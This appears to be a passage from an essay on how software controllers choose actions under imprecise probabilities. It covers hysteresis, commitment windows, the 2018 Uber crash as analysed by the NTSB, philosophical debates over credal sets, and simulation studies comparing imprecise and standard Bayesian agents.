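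Software agents miss deadlines for more ordinary reasons. A search through many possible acts may run too long, a language model may still be working through a problem when its answer is due, or an operator may not reply. A timer handles all of these cases, because the program only has to compare two stored numbers to know that time is up. The designer should have one component make that comparison and tell the others. Letting the repair program and the flow program each judge whether the operator's reply came in time would repeat the spacecraft's mistake on a slower timescale, because one might start a repair while the other carries out the fallback.

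### Switching back and forth

A more common fault in software is that the agent decides promptly but keeps reversing its decisions. Suppose the controller updates its best guess every second, and noise in the readings moves that guess between 0.49 and 0.51. The controller sends for the recalibration tool, cancels the request, shuts off the water to reach the valve, turns the water back on, and so on. Each decision takes microseconds and is correct for the reading it uses, but the controller never completes a repair.

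The standard fix is hysteresis, setting a higher threshold for leaving an act than for staying with it. For example, a controller that has chosen recalibration could switch to the valve only when its best guess of p rises above 0.55, and switch back only when it falls below 0.45. Noise between 0.49 and 0.51 then doesn't cause a switch. The drawback is that the controller sometimes stays with the slightly worse repair. At p = 0.55, the valve is worth 55 and recalibration is worth 45, so the controller loses at most 10 by staying with recalibration. If changing repairs halfway also loses about 10, the band between the thresholds is about the right width. The band also has to be wider than the noise, or the controller will still switch back and forth.

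With hysteresis, once the controller has switched, the best guess has to fall by 0.1 before it switches back. There are still balance points, because a reading can be exactly 0.55.

The status-quo rule has the same effect. If the interval extends 0.1 either side of m, the controller switches from recalibration to the valve only when m is above 0.6, and back only when m is below 0.4. A wider credal set makes the controller steadier still. This is a practical advantage, but a designer can get the same steadiness from a best guess and a band of equal width.

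Another remedy is a commitment window, during which the controller continues the act it has started and ignores new readings. If recalibration takes ten minutes, a ten-minute window lets the controller finish. Unlike hysteresis, a window makes the controller ignore even large changes in the readings, so the designer should list the alarms that may interrupt it. The act the window protects should also be safe to continue. Before an irreversible step, such as removing the old valve, the controller should check the latest readings even if the window is still open.

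### The Uber crash of March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did in the last six seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
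|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, and the software put her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
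| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary and partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Predicted a collision that steering could no longer avoid, and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |

The changes of label did harm because whenever an object's type changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and predicted its path from the new type alone. An unknown object had no expected direction of travel, so the software treated it as standing still. As a result, it tracked the woman until the crash without predicting that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

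The one-second delay before the crash was deliberate. When avoiding a collision called for braking harder than a set limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 60 feet in that time. By the end of that second, braking within the limit could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

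This resulted from a rule that threw away useful information and a fixed delay that Uber had chosen, rather than from metastability in the strict sense. The software gave a definite answer each time, and the system reported no sensor or system failure. The label changes also went on for over a second, whereas metastability in a modern chip normally lasts picoseconds.

Hysteresis on the label alone might not have helped. If the software had kept the label "vehicle" from 3.9 seconds before impact, it would have continued to predict that she would travel along the next lane. It needed to retain the fact that something was moving across the road towards the car's lane, which did not depend on the label. The software could then have slowed the car without first classifying the object.

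The suppression of braking worked as a commitment window, but for one second it committed the car to the wrong act, continuing at about 40 miles per hour. Such a window can be reasonable if there is a reliable fallback while it lasts, and the NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may make technical sense in a system prone to false alarms. Here the fallback was the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone and got no alert when the suppression began. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

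Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to stop suppressing braking, and to brake hard even when this can only soften a collision. The company reported that a newer version, run on the sensor data from the crash, classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. That version had other improvements too, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the earlier positions.

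## Testing whether the credal set still does any work

A single best guess with a band of thresholds can keep the pump controller as steady as the status-quo rule does, without a credal set. The same substitution may work elsewhere. Once a tie-breaker settles every choice, the controller performs one act in each situation, and some simpler agent without a credal set would perform the same acts. The objection is that the credal set is therefore unnecessary.

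*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) presents the objection as a dilemma. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow runs from 0.1 to 0.8. You can hardly act as if rain were both 10% and 80% probable. If you pick one value and always act on it, it is unclear in what sense your probability is imprecise. Lennertz lists Elga, Roger White and Cian Dorr among the philosophers who argue that no plausible rule connects imprecise probabilities with action, and that people therefore shouldn't have them.

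At the pumping station, with p between 0.25 and 0.75, the objection looks strong.

| Tie-breaker | Act chosen | A simpler agent that does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess of 0.6 | A, replace the valve | One whose only probability is 0.6 |
| E-admissibility, then reversibility | B, recalibrate the sensor | One whose only probability is below 0.5 |
| Maximality, then the worst-case rule | C, run at reduced flow | One that always reduces the flow |
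| Status-quo rule, starting from N | N, do nothing | One that never changes course |

The credal set and the payoffs are the same in every row, yet the controller performs a different act in each. Predicting its behaviour here requires knowing the tie-breaker but not the set. However, no single probability can account for the choice of C or N, because neither act is best at any p. The claim that the controller really has one probability therefore fits only the first two rows.

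Thornley's winning essay comes close to accepting the objection. He concludes that people without a precise probability should pick a distribution from their set and maximise expected value under it, which takes them "almost back" to where they began. When a reader asked how to choose among several acts that are each uniquely best under some distribution, he said he would first check for other moral considerations, such as duties. If they didn't settle the matter, he would use the probability he would give if forced to name one. A commenter thought even "almost back" went too far, because someone with a single probability has to use it for every decision, whereas Thornley's rule lets a person use one distribution today and another tomorrow. Thornley agreed that he may have overstated the point.

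Another entry in the same competition argued that maximality discards most of what a credal set contains. If a probability runs from 0.45 to 0.65, the rule uses only the two ends. Most of that interval also lies above 0.5, which favours the proposition, but if one act is better below 0.5 and the other is better above it, maximality permits both. The entrant compared this to an agent with exactly even odds.

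The entrant is right about the values between the ends, but the comparison with even odds fails if one of the acts improves slightly. With p from 0.45 to 0.65, replacing the valve needs a bonus of just over 10 to beat recalibration throughout the interval, and recalibration needs just over 30 to beat replacement. For an agent with even odds, any bonus would settle the choice. The interval's lean towards a faulty valve also matters when new evidence arrives. A test result only 1.23 times as likely with a faulty valve as with a faulty sensor lifts the whole interval above 0.5, whereas a result would have to be about 1.86 times as likely with a faulty sensor to push the whole interval below 0.5.

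### An idle filter and an idle set

Many tie-breakers run after a filter, a rule such as maximality or E-admissibility that shortens the list of acts. The credal set may affect the choice even when the filter doesn't, so a designer has to check the two separately.

If the tie-breaker is a fixed best guess from inside the credal set, the set affects the controller only by limiting which guesses its designer may use. With a guess of p = 0.6, the act with the highest expected utility is best under at least one distribution in the set, so it is E-admissible by definition, and filtering for E-admissibility first can't remove it. Widening or narrowing the interval doesn't change the choice either, as long as the guess stays at 0.6.

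The set does matter if the software computes the guess from it. A controller that uses the midpoint has a guess of 0.5 when the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75, which leaves the repairs tied. If the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.65, the guess is 0.55 and replacing the valve is ahead by 10. (The midpoint is not a safe general method. With three or more possible faults, the midpoints of their intervals need not add up to 1.)

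Under the worst-case rule, the filter never changes the choice, because the rule never picks a dominated act. The credal set still affects the choice, because it determines each act's lowest expected utility. When the interval narrows from 0.25–0.75 to 0.45–0.65, the lowest expected utility of replacing the valve rises from 25 to 45, and the controller switches from reducing the flow to replacing the valve.

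An observer could measure the set from the prices such a controller would pay. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains the method with two bets on a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition. One pays 100 if the ball is red, and the other pays 100 if it isn't. An agent with any single probability for red values the two bets at a total of 100. Under the worst-case rule, the first bet is worth 100 times the lowest probability of red, and the second is worth 100 times one minus the highest. The total is less than 100 whenever the lowest and highest probabilities differ.

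The two repairs are a pair of bets of this kind. With the full interval, each is worth 25 under the worst-case rule, so the total is 50. If p ranges from 0.35 to 0.65, the total is 70. The shortfall from 100 is always 100 times the width of the interval. An agent with the same utilities but a single probability would have no shortfall.

The filter also makes some difference when applied before the worst-case rule if it removes acts that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), gives an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all do. Both bets have expected values ranging from £0 to £1, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. The second bet is never better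 than the first and is usually much worse, so such a filter removes it.

But the credal set can also affect the choice for the worse. Suppose we sweeten the bet on ten heads so that it also pays a penny whatever happens. Its lowest expected value is then a penny, so the worst-case rule selects it over the bet on one toss. Yet if the chance of heads is 0.7, the sweetened bet is worth less than four pence and the bet on one toss is worth 70. The filter doesn't remove the sweetened bet, because that bet is better when the chance of heads is very close to 0 or 1.

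### Other effects of the set

The E-admissibility filter can be essential when a tie-breaker uses information unrelated to expected utility. A preference for reversible acts selects recalibration only because the filter has already removed reduced flow and doing nothing. When p is between 0.55 and 0.65, the filter also removes recalibration, and the controller replaces the valve even though that is irreversible.

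How much a filter excludes depends on the interval. Across the station's full interval, maximality excludes nothing, so it has no effect whichever tie-breaker follows it. If the filter never excludes an act in the controller's actual decisions, a designer can't defend it by saying that it excludes some in principle.

The set can also trigger a fallback. A controller that asks the operator whenever several acts remain open will ask at the station, whereas one with a best guess of 0.6 calculates that replacing the valve is ahead by 20 and has no reason to ask. A designer could build a similar trigger without a set. One critic of imprecise probabilities would rather state a single probability and how far it would be likely to move after, say, eight hours of research. The controller could then ask whenever a likely movement would change its choice. This is a real alternative to the set, but unlike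 a bare best guess, it still records that the evidence leaves the probability unsettled.

Defenders of credal sets also use them to explain why a small improvement doesn't settle some choices. The set can explain this pattern, but the tie-breaker determines whether the controller shows it. Suppose replacing the valve comes with a bonus of 1. Applied after E-admissibility, the worst-case rule scores replacement at 26 and recalibration at 25, so the bonus settles the choice. A controller that prefers reversible acts would still recalibrate unless the bonus exceeded 50.

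A critic could reproduce that second controller's choices at the station with a single probability of 0.5 and a premium of 50 for reversibility. But the two agents would act differently if every payoff doubled. The controller with the credal set would then replace the valve only for a bonus of more than 100, because the possible loss from choosing the wrong repair would also double. The agent with the fixed premium would still switch at just over 50. The critic could make the premium grow with the payoffs, but that would reproduce the interval's effect in another form.

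### Rules that only reject

The objection assumes that a theory of credal sets should determine the choice, so that leaving the last step to a tie-breaker counts as a failure. Bradley questions this assumption in a paper on choice functions by distinguishing rules that endorse every act they leave open from rules that only advise against the acts they remove. Bradley compares the second kind to a vegetarian who rejects every meat dish on a menu. The remaining dishes are not all equally good, and the vegetarian may have a favourite.

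Bradley discusses a rule from the philosopher Henry Kyburg that can endorse acts. It keeps an act only if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as every other act's highest. At the station, this rule endorses nothing for the full interval. It still endorses nothing when the interval for p runs from 0.45 to 0.65, because replacing the valve could be worth as little as 45 and recalibrating as much as 55. It endorses replacing the valve only when the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.65.

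Bradley finds no rule that is more decisive than maximality and free of serious flaws. For example, E-admissibility allows the controller to choose reduced flow when the only alternative is replacing the valve, or when it is recalibration, but forbids reduced flow when both repairs are available. Levi's procedure, which applies the worst-case rule after E-admissibility, has the flaws of both rules, and its verdict on an option can depend on what else is available. Bradley therefore treats avoiding dominated acts as a necessary condition for rational choice, and doubts that any rule for credal sets gives a sufficient one.

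This is a good answer to the charge that the set is useless when it fails to select one act, but it doesn't justify the act that the tie-breaker selects. If the controller reduces the flow because of the worst-case rule, its designer can say that maximality did not reject that act, but has to give a separate reason for preferring it to recalibration. On this account, the set also contributes little when the interval is so wide that maximality rejects nothing.

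### Adopting a probability in order to act

The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose 2015 account Lennertz develops, holds that an agent with imprecise probabilities acts by identifying with one precise distribution from its set. The agent may later identify with a different one without new evidence. In her example, you can't tell whether your elderly mother would be happier living with you or with your sister in a distant city. You conclude that she will stay with you, and refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 frequent flyer miles because she would use the tickets. The next morning you have second thoughts, and refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six tickets because you would need the miles to visit her. Accepting both trades would have left you with an extra ticket. Moss thinks you may still have been rational, because you changed your mind in a familiar way.

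She doesn't extend this to every case. People can rarely change what they identify with quickly or easily, so she would usually judge it irrational to refuse both of Elga's bets in quick succession. This limit comes from human psychology, whereas a pump controller can overwrite a stored 0.6 with 0.4 between two readings, so its designer would have to add such a limit deliberately.

Lennertz explains identifying with a probability as a form of acceptance, which means taking something for granted for a particular purpose. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it, and an engineer may accept Newton's laws when calculating where a projectile will land. Someone whose probabilities for rain range from 0.1 to 0.8 can accept a probability of 0.6 while deciding what to pack, and then maximise expected utility as usual. Their belief about the rain stays imprecise, and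 they may accept a different number in another context.

An obvious objection is that this person just has a precise probability that sometimes changes. Moss replied that the difference between the probability you identify with and the one you have is "a distinction without a difference". Lennertz disagrees, because the imprecise belief stays the same even when the accepted number changes for practical reasons. A belief is supposed to change only with the evidence.

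The objection holds for a single choice, since a controller that accepts 0.6 replaces the valve, just as one that believes 0.6 does. The difference can appear only over several choices. Suppose the fault clears, and then an identical alarm sounds with identical evidence. The first controller may accept 0.4 this time and recalibrate the sensor, but the second has no reason to change its choice. Such a change is still weak evidence of a credal set, since a controller whose single probability drifted for no reason could produce the same log.

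The set matters even less if the agent may accept a number outside it, and Lennertz allows this in some cases. If complex weather models give a probability of rain between 51.073% and 54.924%, accepting 50% can make a calculation easier without affecting the result. In another case, your evidence makes it either 1% or 99% likely that your team won last night, and you can't work out which. You can win $100 by guessing the result, and for $20 you can first call a friend who knows it. Calling is not the best option at either probability, because guessing is worth $99 and calling is worth $80. Accepting 50% makes guessing worth only $50, so you call. That seems sensible, but the number that guides the choice is one your evidence has excluded. (The problem disappears if the credal set includes every average of its members, as Levi required.)

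Bradley's *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019) also argues that it is hard to explain, under the rules of Moss, Rinard or Rohan Sud, why someone would consistently prefer known chances to unknown ones over a series of choices. With Ellsberg's three-colour urn, people usually bet on red over blue, and then on "not red" over "not blue". Justifying both choices takes two different probabilities for blue. If the choices come in quick succession, a limit on switching probabilities that makes it irrational to refuse Elga's bets would also make this common pattern irrational.

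Lennertz answers that what matters is whether the choices belong to the same inquiry, not how much time separates them. He argues that the urn questions call for different assumptions because a preference for known chances favours a low estimate for blue in the first and a high one in the second. Elga's bets involve no such contrast, so switching assumptions between them would be fickle. This criterion looks too flexible for software, because almost any switch could count as the start of a new inquiry. A designer who adopts it should fix in advance when the controller may accept a new number. One workable rule is to keep the same number until the fault clears. Until then, the controller acts exactly like an agent with a single probability.

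### Nine decision rules against a standard Bayesian

The set might affect the controller's choices without improving their results. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2024) tested this with simulated players that bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player sees four tosses and may bet on the fifth. It keeps its observations from earlier games. The payoffs are set by a price δ, chosen at random between 0 and 1 for each game.

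| Choice | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 1 − δ | −δ |
| Bet on tails | δ − 1 | δ |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

At price δ, a player whose probability of heads is h expects a payoff of h − δ from betting on heads and δ − h from betting on tails. A player with a single probability should therefore bet on heads when h is above δ and on tails when h is below it. For a player with an interval of values for h, one bet is better than both the other bet and abstaining at every value only if δ lies outside the interval. If δ lies inside the interval, the two bets and abstaining are all incomparable, so the choice depends on the decision rule.

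The standard Bayesian player, called Stan, starts with a flat distribution over the coin's possible biases. After n tosses with k heads, its probability for heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The imprecise players start with a set of distributions, some favouring heads and some favouring tails, and update each one by Bayes' rule. Radzvilas and colleagues paired this learning method with nine decision rules. They ran tests of 1,000 games with coins that landed heads 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and gave every player the same tosses and prices.

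In a summary in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis report that Stan earned significantly more on average than the imprecise players. Stan consistently did better than all of them with strongly biased coins. With the other coins, some imprecise players matched Stan but none did better. Stan was also the least likely to have lost money overall, although imprecise players are supposed to be more cautious. Players that abstained avoided some losses but missed early winnings that would have covered later losses.

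The main cause was slow learning. Suppose a set's two extreme members start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for heads, each held as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier tosses. After three heads in four tosses, Stan's probability for heads is about 0.67, while the set still runs from 0.29 to 0.86. At a price of 0.5, Stan bets on heads, but a worst-case player with this set abstains. The set's width after n tosses is 8/(n + 10), so narrowing it to 0.1 takes 70 tosses.

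A follow-up study by Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, counts each player's choices over 1,000 tests for each coin. These are the averages per 1,000 games for the coin that landed heads 90% of the time.

| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstentions | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 899 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
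| Imprecise, optimist | 869 | 131 | 0 | 0 |
| Imprecise, maximum entropy | 835 | 165 | 0 | 0 |
| Imprecise, regret | 856 | 119 | 25 | 0 |
| Imprecise, worst-case | 830 | 93 | 77 | 0 |
| Imprecise, dominance | 830 | 93 | 0 | 77 |

The last player picks at random among heads, tails and abstaining when none beats the others. It did so in 77 of 1,000 games, so the credal set determined the choice in the other 923. Rules that never choose a dominated act must all make the same choice in those 923 games, so switching between them could change at most about 8% of the choices. The share is so small because the player keeps getting evidence from the coin. A controller that rarely learns whether its repair was right would face many more decisions with a wide interval.

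The table also shows that the set affects the choices of players that never abstain. An optimist whose set contained only Stan's flat distribution would act as Stan does. With the larger set, it made 30 fewer bets on heads than Stan, so it chose differently in at least 30 games out of 1,000. The follow-up also updated the interval by Dempster–Shafer theory, a different method of combining evidence that never gives wider bounds and sometimes gives tighter ones. That reduced the worst-case player's abstentions by only about one game in 1,000 and didn't remove Stan's advantage.

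These results are evidence that the set isn't idle and that it can be harmful. But they come from conditions that favour Stan. The five coins' biases are spread evenly around 0.5, so a flat starting distribution suits them, and every toss is informative. No bet can lose more than 1, and abstaining never prevents a catastrophe. A standard Bayesian that began almost certain of tails would have done worse with the coins that favour heads. Radzvilas and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems of this kind and don't think Bayesians should abandon imprecise probabilities because of it.

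### Running the test in both directions

A designer can settle most of this dispute for a particular controller by changing one component at a time, first the tie-breaker and then the credal set, and counting how many choices change in each case. The table shows both steps for the station, using intervals that all contain the best guess of 0.6.

| Tie-breaker | 0.25–0.75 | 0.35–0.65 | 0.45–0.65 | 0.55–0.65 |
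|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of 0.6 | A | A | A | A |
| E-admissibility, then reversibility | B | B | B | A |
| Maximality, then the worst-case rule | C | C | A | A |
| Status-quo rule, starting from N | N | B | A or B | A |

Reading down a column shows the effect of changing the tie-breaker. With the full interval, the four tie-breakers give four different acts. When p is between 0.55 and 0.65, they all lead to replacing the valve, so the designer doesn't need to choose between them.

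Each row shows how the credal set affects a rule's choice. The best guess gives the same act for every interval. The choices under reversibility and the worst-case rule each change once, at different widths. The status-quo rule is the most sensitive to the set, although its first choice is to do nothing. With p between 0.45 and 0.65, every other act beats doing nothing, but the two repairs remain incomparable, so the rule needs its own tie-breaker.

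One menu isn't enough to test a real controller, since almost any single choice is easy to imitate. The designer should take a large sample of past decisions with different payoffs and check whether a single probability reproduces every choice. Suppose a controller that prefers reversible acts runs two stations with the same interval and payoffs. At the first, only recalibration is reversible, and at the second, only replacing the valve is. If the irreversible repair earns a bonus of 1 at each station, the controller still picks the reversible one both times. An agent with one probability and no premium for reversibility can't imitate this, because it would need p to be at most 0.495 at the first station and at least 0.505 at the second.

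Testing the filter's removal takes a separate run. If the choices stay the same without the filter, the designer can delete it and save the computation, but shouldn't delete the credal set unless varying the set also leaves the choices unchanged. Even then, the software may need the set to decide when to ask an operator, so the designer should count changes in both the choices and the number of questions.

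The size of the variation matters too. Doubling an interval's width may change many choices without showing that the controller uses its evidence well. It is more useful to move each end by the amount the evidence leaves uncertain. Under the worst-case rule at the station, with the upper end at 0.65, the controller reduces the flow if the lower end is 0.39 and irreversibly replaces the valve if it is 0.41. One competition entry proposed ignoring a small margin at each end so that an uncertain endpoint couldn't prevent a comparison. A margin of 0.02 would only move the switch from a lower end of 0.40 to 0.38. If the failure records can't distinguish such values, the credal set is changing the choice without any basis in the evidence.
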